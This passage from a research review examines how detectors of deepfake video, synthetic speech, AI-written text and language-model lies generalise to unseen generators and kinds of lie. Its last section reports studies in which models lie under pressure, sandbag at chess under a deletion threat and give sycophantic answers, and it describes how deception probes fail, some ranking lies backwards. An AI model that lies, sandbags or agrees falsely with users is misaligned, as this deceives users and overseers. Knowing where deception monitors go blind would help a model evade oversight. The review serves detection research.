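Training on HunyuanVideo raised the AUROC on Grok Imagine and Veo to above 0.95, higher than on HunyuanVideo itself, so those generators' clips contain usable traces that the old training data had not taught the detector to find. But the retrained detector did no better than before on Kling and worse on LTX. Training on LTX lowered the average over all generators from 0.760 to 0.723. A developer who adds one new generator to the training data cannot tell from in-distribution scores whether detection of other generators will improve, stay the same or get worse.

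Unlike the original detector, the retrained detectors were also trained on real clips that had gone through DF26's processing. Some of the improvement could come from those clips rather than from the new fakes.

### People and detectors make different mistakes

Shykula and colleagues also showed the clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 52.6 percent of the DF26 fakes and mistook 24 percent of the real clips for fakes. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 64 percent, above the 50 percent expected from chance, although Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6 percent detection rate as near chance. GenD-PE's balanced accuracy was also about 64 percent, based on its *equal error rate* of 35.9 percent. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real items it wrongly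 flags.

People and detectors did poorly on different clips. The volunteers flagged 25 percent of the clips that LTX made from a still image, about the same share as for real footage, so they probably couldn't tell the two apart. But three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 0.8 on those clips. The pattern was reversed for Grok Imagine, where people caught 77 percent of the clips. So you can't reliably predict how easily a given detector will catch a video from how realistic it looks.

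### What happens after training on new video models

In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using only open-source video models. They described 1,363 real videos in words and gave the descriptions to eight models. Seven of those models also animated a still from each video. Annotators checked every result and had flawed clips remade. The final set contained 20,445 synthetic videos.

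Twelve detectors built to detect altered faces all had AUROCs above 0.98 on FaceForensics++. When Leotta and colleagues replaced the altered-face videos with fully synthetic ones and kept the same real videos, the AUROCs fell to between 0.45 and 0.87, an average drop of 0.27. Three detectors designed for synthetic video did no better, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59. Strong compression of both real and synthetic videos lowered the average for all 15 detectors from 0.68 to 0.45.

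Leotta and colleagues next trained nine of the face detectors further on the synthetic videos. Eight of them reached AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 on these videos, but some lost much of their ability to detect altered faces. On FaceForensics++, FTCN fell from 0.997 to 0.571 and AltFreezing from 0.986 to 0.655. The other six of the eight kept AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.99. The training included no older fakes and no technique for preserving the detectors' earlier abilities, so these losses show how much performance on older fakes can drop when a detector is simply trained further on the latest data.

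The most encouraging result came from training the nine detectors from scratch on four of the video models and testing them on the other four. Seven had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.99 on the unseen models. AltFreezing's AUROC fell only from 0.992 on the models it was trained on to 0.988 on the new ones. On older collections of altered faces, however, eight of the nine averaged only 0.50 to 0.65. Leotta and colleagues conclude that, for most detectors, synthetic video and altered faces have few features in common.

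Another possible explanation is that the detectors may have learned what FaceForensics++ recordings look like, for instance from their compression, and called everything else fake. The real videos in both training and testing came from FaceForensics++, and the test used the generators' unprocessed output. A detector that learned this would do well on any new video model but badly on the old face swaps, which are altered copies of the same recordings. Testing the retrained detectors against real videos from another source would help distinguish between the explanations.

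### Edited faces, or just small pictures?

A face edit leaves much of a real photograph intact, so it may be harder to detect than a fully synthetic face. Delibaşoğlu (2026) tested this in *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, using DF40, a collection of fakes from 40 deepfake techniques. Delibaşoğlu froze three large general-purpose vision networks and fitted a linear layer to each. The training fakes were about 19,000 fully synthetic faces from GANs and 1,240 face swaps.

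The three detectors were 89 to 99 percent accurate on whole faces generated by Midjourney. They were only 51 to 58 percent accurate on CollabDiff and 32 to 64 percent on StyleCLIP, two sets of edited faces. Delibaşoğlu concludes that edits to part of a face expose a basic limit of such detectors.

The detailed scores don't support that conclusion, because the detectors caught between 94 and 99.9 percent of the edited faces. Almost all their errors were false alarms. On CollabDiff, the published figures imply that they flagged between 79 and 98 percent of the genuine faces. Two of the three detectors were even less accurate on StyleCLIP, partly because only about a quarter of that set is fake, so flagging nearly everything gives an accuracy near 25 percent.

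A likely reason, Delibaşoğlu notes, is that the genuine images in these two sets are only about 90 by 120 pixels. The networks need larger images, and enlarging these blurs their texture. The genuine training images came mostly from high-quality portrait collections, so the detectors may have learned to treat a lack of fine detail as a sign of fakery, which would explain the false alarms. It is unclear whether the detectors can tell an edited face from a genuine one of the same quality.

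### Synthetic speech

ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015, tests detectors of synthetic and converted speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth contest, which drew 53 teams. The organisers used eight methods of faking speech for the training recordings, eight others for the recordings teams could use to tune their detectors, and 16 more for the final test. No method or speaker appears in more than one set, so every method in the final test is new to detectors entered under the closed rules, which allow no outside data. The open rules let teams use other recordings and pretrained models.

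Many entries did well, but they did worse on recordings compressed by a neural network and on adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters the sound specifically to fool a detector. Both weaknesses appeared only at the final stage, because the training set contained neither kind of recording.

The organisers also stopped using the equal error rate as their main score. Using that rate means assuming that the best threshold can be chosen after seeing the test data, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Their new main score weights errors by how serious they are, but still uses the best threshold for the test data. A second score uses a threshold set in advance, so a large gap between the two scores shows that this threshold was badly placed.

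Commercial detectors have since come close to perfect scores on this test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14 percent for its own system and 0.38 to 0.79 percent for four others. One company's original contest entry had a rate of 5.5 percent. But the newer systems did not have to follow the closed rules, so their developers could train on any recordings, including ones made with the same speech generators as the test. The low error rates therefore don't show how well these detectors handle an unfamiliar generator.

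Speech detectors that researchers can download have done much worse on recordings from social media than on contest recordings. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. They tested 11 detectors, most of which had been almost perfect on recordings from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. On the new collection, all 11 had equal error rates between 40 and 50 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. One detector's equal error rate rose from 0.15 percent on the 2019 contest recordings to 7.25 percent on In-the-Wild, an older collection of English recordings from YouTube, and to 49.4 percent on ML-ITW.

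Li and colleagues also trained that detector's architecture on eight datasets. Better training data helped considerably, but the error rate on ML-ITW was still 27.7 percent with the best dataset, compared with 49.4 percent with the worst, the 2019 contest data.

ML-ITW differs from the contest data in language, recording conditions and compression as well as in speech generators. The mix of real and fake speech also varies by platform. YouTube supplied about 5,900 real segments and 500 fake ones, while Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, supplied about 200 real and 1,100 fake. A detector that reacts to a platform's compression could score much better or worse because of this imbalance. Performance also varied widely and inconsistently across languages. On French, one detector had an error rate of 16 percent and another had 80 percent, which means that the second usually rated fake speech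 as more likely to be real than real speech.

Detectors can do well on a broad range of test sets. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, compared 15 systems on 14 datasets and found that many had high error rates on data unlike their training data. By July 2026, a newer proprietary detector averaged 98.8 percent accuracy on the same 14 datasets, according to *Teffic-Audio* (2026). It scored 98.7 percent on In-the-Wild, and its lowest score was 93 percent. These results show that synthetic speech from varied sources can be detected. But all 14 datasets were established tests by then, so developers could prepare for the kinds of fakes they contain.

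### Contests with hidden test data

In a blind contest, the organisers keep the test data private and run the entrants' programs on it themselves, so developers can't tune their detectors to the test items.

Facebook and its partners organised a large early example, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. They released more than 100,000 videos of 3,426 paid actors, whose faces several programs had swapped or altered. The best entry on the public test set was about 83 percent accurate. On a hidden set that included videos made outside the contest, the winning entry was only about 65 percent accurate, and the order of the top entries changed considerably.

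The SAFE Synthetic Video Detection Challenge applied the same idea to generated video in 2025. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, report more than 600 submissions from 12 teams over 90 days. Teams uploaded their detectors, and the organisers ran them on identical hardware with no internet connection. The organisers released no test videos during the contest, not even examples.

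The first task was to separate real videos from the unmodified output of 13 generators. The real videos came from 21 kinds of source, including drone footage, lectures, sports and old films. The organisers prompted ten of the generators with frames and descriptions from the real videos, so that the real and fake videos had similar content.

During the contest, teams could see their scores on six of the generators and 10 of the real sources, under anonymous labels. They received no scores for the other seven generators and 11 real sources until the end. Detectors had to label every video as real or generated, so each team had to choose a threshold. The main score was balanced accuracy, so a badly placed threshold lowered a team's score.

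Two of the contest entries are among the clearest examples of successful transfer in video detection. The winning team, from the University of Naples, trained on four video models, none of which appeared in the contest, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.86 and an AUROC of 0.93. A baseline detector trained on older video models scored 0.68 and 0.74. Another team reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 after training on fakes from only one model, Wan 2.2, a later version of one of the test generators.

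The top five teams had a mean AUROC of 0.94 on the six visible generators, for which they had received scores, and 0.84 on the seven hidden ones. For real sources, the mean was 0.89 on both the visible and the hidden ones. Teams could submit three times a day and may have used the scores to tune their detectors to the visible generators. The hidden group also contained more unusual material, such as simulated driving scenes and people animated from sound, which could account for some or all of the gap.

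In a second task, the organisers applied 14 common kinds of processing, including compression, resizing and added captions, and the winning team's balanced accuracy fell to 0.74. Across the top teams, mean AUROC dropped from 0.88 on unmodified videos to 0.77 after one common type of compression, and to 0.62 when the organisers played the videos on a screen and filmed it with a webcam. Added noise mainly caused the winning detector to miss fakes, while filming a screen made it flag more real videos as fake.

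Even on unprocessed videos, the winning detector flagged 12 percent of the real ones as fake. Trapeznikov and colleagues note that none of the detectors could work at a false positive rate below 1 percent, the level a platform screening millions of uploads would need.

Entrants in a blind contest can't see the test videos, but they may have trained their detectors on videos from the same generators. SAFE did not require teams to disclose their training data. One leading team reported training on more than 45 generators, with limited overlap with those in the contest. Its score therefore covers both seen and unseen generators, whereas the Naples result comes from a test on unseen generators.

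### Why a failed test rarely reveals its cause

A low score on a new source shows that the detector fails on that source at the threshold used. The same detector may work on another source, as the differences between Veo and Wan in DF26 show. Explaining the failure is harder because a new source usually changes several things at once.

The better tests control some of the differences between real and fake clips. DF26 matches the people and settings, and SynthForensics compresses both kinds of clip the same way in some comparisons. But a real clip has passed through a camera, an editor's software and often a website before it enters the collection, and a generated clip has not. If detectors respond to this history, giving both clips the same final format may not remove the difference. Deepfakes collected from social media have a more realistic history, but researchers often don't know which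 generator made them.

Retraining a detector can help narrow down why it failed. GenD-PE improved on Grok Imagine after training on HunyuanVideo, which rules out the explanation that Grok's clips were too realistic to distinguish from the real ones in DF26. The detector could have learned to recognize either a trace of video generation or a difference in how the real clips had been processed.

Good scores can be just as hard to interpret. Pagon and colleagues (2026) audit image, video and audio benchmarks by training a linear probe on the features of a frozen, general-purpose network. They argue that if the probe nearly matches a specialised detector, the benchmark mostly measures general understanding of images or sound rather than skill at finding forgeries. A high probe score could also mean that the fakes have an obvious flaw that any good set of features captures. To distinguish these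 cases, researchers have to change one property of the test items at a time, for example by processing real images the same way as the fakes, and check whether the detector's scores change.

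## AI-text detectors tested on unseen language models

Some detectors score how predictable a text is to a reference model. They are called *zero-shot* because they need no examples of machine writing to learn from. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a University of Waterloo thesis, compared a zero-shot detector with trained classifiers on text from eight OpenAI and Anthropic models released between March 2023 and May 2025. The zero-shot detector missed nearly all the academic writing produced by the newer models. The trained classifiers did well on the models they had learned from, but often much worse on others.

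### How Binoculars scores a text

David's zero-shot detector was Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. It corrects a weakness of using perplexity alone. If someone asks a chatbot to write about a capybara astrophysicist, the answer will contain very unlikely combinations of words, and a detector without access to the request may therefore classify the answer as human-written.

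Binoculars compares how surprising a text's words are with how surprising they should be in context. It uses two reference models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is Falcon-7B with further training in following instructions.

1. Run the text through both models and record their next-token probabilities at each position.
2. Take the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the Instruct model. This is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually came next, where surprise is the negative logarithm of a token's probability.
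3. At each position, work out how surprised the Instruct model would be on average if Falcon-7B picked the next token. The average of this over the text is the logarithm of the *cross-perplexity*.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3. A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written.

GPT-4's answer to the capybara request had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The passage was odd, but its words were still more predictable than the reference models would suggest.

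This example shows how a different writer can change the score. Suppose only three words can come next at every position. Falcon-7B gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the Instruct model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the Instruct model, the three words have surprise values of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, which average 0.93 when weighted by Falcon-7B's probabilities.

| How often the writer picks each word | Average surprise | Score |
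|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 65%, 25%, 10% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The last writer chooses words exactly as Falcon-7B does and scores 1, about the average for human text. Binoculars therefore detects writers that favour Falcon's likely words more strongly than Falcon-7B does. The second writer also favours these words more strongly, but not by enough to score below the threshold.

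A newer model could favour different words from Falcon because it learned from different text or because later training changed its word choices. Binoculars divides by the cross-perplexity, which corrects for an unusual topic but not for this difference. Hans and colleagues speculated that Binoculars works on unseen models because modern language models have nearly identical components and learned largely from web text of similar periods. If so, it should work less well on models that differ more from Falcon in these respects.

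In its developers' own tests, Binoculars detected over 90 percent of texts from ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. Some human text also scored as machine-written. For example, the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised, scored 0.76.

### Newer models escape Binoculars

David took human texts from three genres: scientific writing, BBC news, and stories from a Reddit writing forum. Each language model wrote a counterpart to each human text from its title, summary or story prompt. David removed formatting differences and cut the texts to at most 256 tokens. The table shows the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The Claude models were not tested on news.

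| Writer | Academic | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | – | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | – | 81% |

Genre affected detection about as much as the model did. For GPT-3.5 text, Binoculars' detection rate was 58 percentage points lower on news articles than on stories. Its rate was 40 to 62 points lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, depending on the genre. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap between stories and academic text was 75 points. Detection generally declined with newer models, but Binoculars caught more stories by Claude 4 Sonnet than by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

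David suggests that newer models write more like people. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on a given model's output caught at least 95 percent of that model's texts in every genre at the same false positive rate. The newer models' writing still differed from human writing in ways that Binoculars missed or only partly measured.

Much of the failure doesn't show up in AUROC. On academic texts by GPT-4.1, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.93 but caught none of them at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts. If the scores for human and machine texts formed two equally wide bell curves, as in the worked example, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean catching about 41 percent at that threshold. So a small group of human texts must have scored as more machine-like than almost any of the GPT-4.1 texts.

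Such a group can be very small. David had only about 330 human texts per genre for GPT-4.1, before setting any aside for testing, so 1 percent is at most three texts. This makes individual results for that model unreliable. But small samples don't explain the overall pattern, because David had about 2,000 human texts per genre for GPT-4o, and Binoculars still detected none of the academic texts.

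### Old to new, and new to old

David then trained classifiers on one model at a time and tested them on the others from the same company. The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. This transfer matrix gives the share of texts caught at 1 percent false positives, averaged over ten training runs:

| Trained on | GPT-3.5 texts | GPT-4o texts | GPT-4.1 texts | o4-mini texts |
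|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The classifier trained on GPT-3.5 detected 22 percent of o4-mini's texts, while the one trained on o4-mini detected 56 percent of GPT-3.5's. David concludes that classifiers generally transfer better from newer models to older ones than the reverse.

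Almost all of this asymmetry comes from o4-mini, however. Among the other three OpenAI models, classifiers caught an average of 77 percent of a newer model's texts and 78 percent of an older model's. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in the same month, April 2025, yet the o4-mini classifier caught 96 percent of GPT-4.1's texts, while the GPT-4.1 classifier caught only 75 percent of o4-mini's. Unlike the other three, o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering.

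The rule also fails for the Claude models. A classifier trained on Claude 3 Opus, the oldest, caught 58 percent of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48 percent of Claude 3 Opus's. Classifiers transferred well among the three later Claude models, scoring 79 to 92 percent.

Crowding out could explain the results for o4-mini. GPT-3.5's writing may have obvious patterns that o4-mini's lacks, while some of the subtler patterns in o4-mini's writing may also occur in GPT-3.5's. David did not test this, which would require identifying the features each classifier uses. The amount of training data can't easily explain the difference, because the o4-mini classifier was trained on far fewer examples than the GPT-3.5 one.

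Training on text from many models did not produce a dependable detector. David trained a larger classifier on text from all eight models and set its threshold for 0.1 percent false positives. On GPT-4o, one of the models in the training set, three runs with different random seeds caught 8, 16 and 90 percent of the texts. This is a severe case of underspecification, made worse because so few human texts determine such a strict threshold. When David instead set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the machine texts, the average false positive rate was about 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each of the eight models.

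### A new model, a new prompt or a new subject

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) separated the effects of changing the model, the prompt and the subject in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They had seven open language models write counterparts to 12,000 human texts in four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Each model used six prompting strategies, which produced 504,000 machine texts in total. They removed telltale openings such as "Certainly!", bullet points and other formatting.

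The study trained a separate classifier on each of the 168 combinations of model, domain and prompt, and did this with two different underlying networks. It then changed one condition at a time. Accuracy was almost perfect when nothing changed.

- **New subject:** This did the most damage. Classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57 percent accurate on news, where guessing gives 50 percent. Those trained on reviews or answers to questions did better on news.
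- **New prompt:** Most changes of prompt had little effect. The exception was a prompt that included three human texts as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80 and 89 percent when classifiers moved to or from texts written this way, perhaps because the examples led the models to imitate human style.
- **New model:** Classifiers trained on the Qwen models or Solar did poorly on Llama's texts. Transfer among the other models was more stable.

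These are accuracies on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so they are not comparable with David's detection rates. They also don't show whether the classifiers missed machine texts or flagged human ones. Either error is possible, because a new subject changes both the human and the machine texts.

Hans and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made little difference to Binoculars' detection rate. They told a Llama model to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, in a less robotic way, or like a pirate. The pirate instruction had the largest effect, raising the share of missed texts by only one percentage point.

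### Why correlations don't explain the failures

Xia and colleagues tried to explain the drops in accuracy with 80 measurable features of language, such as verb tense, pronouns, passive voice and sentence length. For each feature, they measured the gap between human and machine texts in the training data and again in the test data. The difference between the two gaps is the feature's *shift*. They correlated these shifts with the detectors' accuracy.

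For transfer between models, the strongest correlation with accuracy was 0.42, for past-tense verbs with one of the two underlying networks, which explains about 17 percent of the variation in accuracy. With the other network, the strongest correlation was 0.39, for the pronoun "it". For transfer between prompts, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.12 overall.

Some correlations were much higher within a single combination of model and domain. On reviews written by Llama, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy across prompts. But each such figure is the highest correlation among 80 features, calculated from only 36 accuracy scores. If the features were independent and unrelated to accuracy, the highest correlation would still typically be a little above 0.4. The 36 scores also come from only six classifiers, which makes large chance correlations more likely.

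Xia and colleagues therefore corrected the overall results for the number of features tested. Under the stricter correction, transfer between models still had 15 significant features with one network and 28 with the other. Transfer between subjects, where accuracy had fallen furthest, had none. It also had the fewest scores, 112 compared with 196 for transfer between models, so a real effect would have been harder to confirm.

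Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that a classifier uses the feature. Abstracts contain more passive verbs than news, but they also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and structure. The classifier may rely on any of these, or on a feature outside the list of 80. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would take controlled changes to the texts, such as rewriting passive sentences as active ones and changing nothing else.

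Their formula may also miss some causes because it gives each shift a plus or minus sign. If moving from Qwen to Llama is a shift of +2, moving from Llama to Qwen is about −2, so a feature that harmed transfer equally in both directions would have a correlation near zero. The method mainly detects features associated with transfer that is worse in one direction than the other.

### Whole books and unknown authors

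Longer texts give a detector more evidence, but they don't remove the problem of unseen models. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five recent language models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They tested *authorship attribution*, or identifying which model wrote a book. The benchmark has no human-written books, so the results bear only indirectly on detection.

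They tested three kinds of change: a new genre, a new language, and a book written by a model absent from the training data. In the last case, the correct response is to name none of the known models. They measured performance with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and mistaken attributions and gives every model equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

The classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of books when trained on 10 to 30 books per model. A new genre lowered its score by roughly 0.1 on average, and an unseen model lowered it by nearly 0.5. Greco and colleagues suggest that the classifier became overconfident and attributed books from unseen models to models in its training data. The average score of a much simpler method, which counts short sequences of characters and words, did not drop on unseen models.

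In the genre test, a classifier that relied on genre to identify the author would have confused DeepSeek with Gemini Pro. DeepSeek's training books were all literature and its new-genre books were all history, whereas Gemini Pro's training books included history and its new-genre books were literature. But the test sets contain only a few dozen books per language, so small differences in score mean little.

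A new language hurt the simpler methods most, and their scores mostly fell to nearly zero. XLM-RoBERTa often still scored well. After training on Italian books, it scored 0.98 on Spanish and 0.81 on Chinese. More training data did not always help. When XLM-RoBERTa was trained on more Russian books, its average score on other languages fell from about 0.61 to 0.41, even though its score on familiar Russian books rose.

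A new subject hurt Xia and colleagues' classifiers most, while an unseen model hurt XLM-RoBERTa more than a new genre did. These rankings depend on how large each change was. Going from abstracts to news is a big change, and the seven models Xia and colleagues used are closer in age than GPT-3.5 and o4-mini. Recognising an unknown author is also a different task from recognising machine text.

### Signature words that come and go

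Single words provide a simple example of a trace that expires. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases linked to language models. The share of articles containing each word shows very different histories:

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
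| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscoring | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 17.2% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, while others kept spreading. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall of "delve" in 2.5 million papers from other collections. Of the 14,484 words tracked, 796 surged after 2022 and 71 rose and then dropped.

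If language models caused the whole increase in articles containing "delve" since 2021, a detector that flagged every article with the word would have been correct in about 90 percent of its flags in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025. But the articles it correctly flagged would have fallen from 4.4 percent of all articles to about 1.6 percent. The word would still be fairly good evidence of machine writing, though the detector would miss far more machine-written text than before. The assumption favors the detector, since vocabulary also changes for other reasons, including people picking up words from chatbots.

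In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words month by month in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named several of them as signs of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta therefore think that authors began to avoid these words or edit them out. The decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, so that model could not have started it, as other researchers had suggested. Newer models may still have contributed to the later fall. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers would find suspicious because it is so common, kept rising.

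Geng and Trotta also had GPT-4o-mini revise real abstracts and ran Binoculars on both versions. The revision clearly changed the word frequencies but barely changed the Binoculars scores. The average score of published abstracts stayed about the same from 2018 to 2025, although word counts suggest that language model use grew. Counting words across thousands of papers can therefore reveal a change that Binoculars misses, but it can't identify which papers a model helped to write.

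## Lie detectors and deception probes tested on unseen kinds of lie

Giving a language model a new role or putting it under a new pressure affects a lie detector much as a new generator affects a deepfake detector, even if the language model stays the same. Detectors based on asking the model whether it lied and probes that read its activations both usually do worse on lies unlike those in their training data. But probes have transferred well in some tests, so researchers disagree about whether models have a general internal signal of deception that probes miss when trained on a narrow range of lies.

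### Asking a model whether it lied

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of models, in 12 settings that tempt a model to lie on-policy. In one, a model playing a family's publicist denies that a relative was convicted of a crime. In another, a model picks a weak chess move under instructions that threaten it with deletion if it plays too well. In a third, a star marks one option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses that option and then justifies its choice without mentioning the star.

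To label the responses, the researchers asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, it counted as a possible lie, which GPT-5 then checked with access to the correct answer. This check changed about a quarter of all labels.

The detectors in this study are Gemma 3 models that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned to say whether they had lied, not activation probes. Fine-tuning on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

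Training on more datasets did not improve performance on new types of lie. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface. For example, a detector trained on false denials of one ability also worked on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) at chess. Detectors trained on one kind of sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, worked fairly well on other kinds. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, even though both sets of scenarios came from the same benchmark.

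Prompting a large model worked much better. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with no fine-tuning, while small models were near chance. Models of all sizes did better when asked what "the assistant" had done than when asked what "you" had done. Cooney and colleagues also found that detection of prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models, but their probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

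Qwen may have achieved its near-perfect scores without access to its own beliefs. In some settings the instructions explicitly told the model to lie, which any careful reader of the full conversation could notice. GPT-5 also decided the final labels, so part of the agreement may come from the two models judging transcripts in similar ways. The attempt to fine-tune Qwen was inconclusive because its score already left little room for improvement.

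Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. First, a model may not know why it gave an answer. In the star example, it may honestly invent a reason because the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence. Second, some supposed lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model switches its answer because of how the user phrased the question. Third, playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its usual belief would not be a lie. In each case, the detector can still score well on familiar types of lie by learning to recognize the setting.

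### Probes that rank lies backwards

Activation probes can fail more severely. An informal replication tested five small open models (1 to 9 billion parameters) on three datasets released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: role-played lies, lies about insider trading, and sandbagging. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from that dataset, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on datasets the probes weren't trained on, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

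The role-play probes did worst on sandbagging. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than sandbagged ones. This reversal appeared in all five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so it can't be due to chance.

Multiplying every score by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843, but it would also make the probe fail on its training data, as with generator C in the worked example. Only 11 of the 30 cross-dataset AUROCs were below 0.5, so reversing every probe would have made most of the results worse. An operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know whether to reverse the scores, and with those examples, training a new probe would usually make more sense.

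Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of these responses, and the small models only processed the text. The probes therefore measure how one model represents another model's lies, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not encode that an answer is false. Yet probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model, including the smallest, which suggests that they may have relied on a superficial cue in the text. The datasets also differ in format, with free conversations for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging.

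The reversal also doesn't always occur with these kinds of lie. Yoo and Skapars moved a probe from role-play to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same five models, and got 0.606, where the replication got 0.157. They read a layer about halfway through the model, while the replication read one about a quarter of the way through. The studies also prepared their data differently, so the layer may not fully explain the difference.

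But changing only the layer can reverse a ranking. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested a logistic probe in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on detecting deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Its AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two-thirds of the way through.

The same study found an even clearer reversal when the model falsely denied knowing how to perform a hazardous task. Five kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. A plausible but untested explanation is that the probes had learned to associate caution with honesty. The lies in this dataset resemble cautious refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge, so such probes would rank them backwards. A new probe trained within the dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95, which shows that the model's activations distinguished the two groups, although this probe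 used activations recorded after a follow-up question instead of during the original answer. In a Gemma model, the five kinds of probe were closer to chance, at 0.35 to 0.54.

### Good transfer between five kinds of truth

The main evidence for a more general signal comes from Ying and colleagues, who trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
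- **Empirical:** Paris is the capital of France.
- **Logical:** if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
- **Fictional:** Peter Pan can fly.
- **Ethical:** a judgement that an action is or isn't wrong.

For most of the five types, the data pairs true statements with false versions made in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number, or substituting a wrong name, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting negation. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on some, but not all, of the older tests of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging.

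The detectors failed on two new kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again with the user claiming to be an expert and suggesting an answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the user's, they counted the response as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user suggested the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a detector can't tell them apart by agreement alone.

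It is less certain that the model was lying. It switched answers more often when it had been less confident in its original one, so the expert may have persuaded it in some cases. A truth probe that rated such an answer as honest would be right. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only answers that the model had originally given a probability above one half. They got similar results when they instead kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

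The second new kind was *expectation-inverted* lying, which uses the prompt about playing a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. This separates whether a statement is false from whether it violates the user's expectations, which usually go together.

These labels are the wrong way round under the more common definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. The probes' poor transfer to this dataset is therefore good evidence that they don't track violated expectations, but weak evidence that they miss lies.

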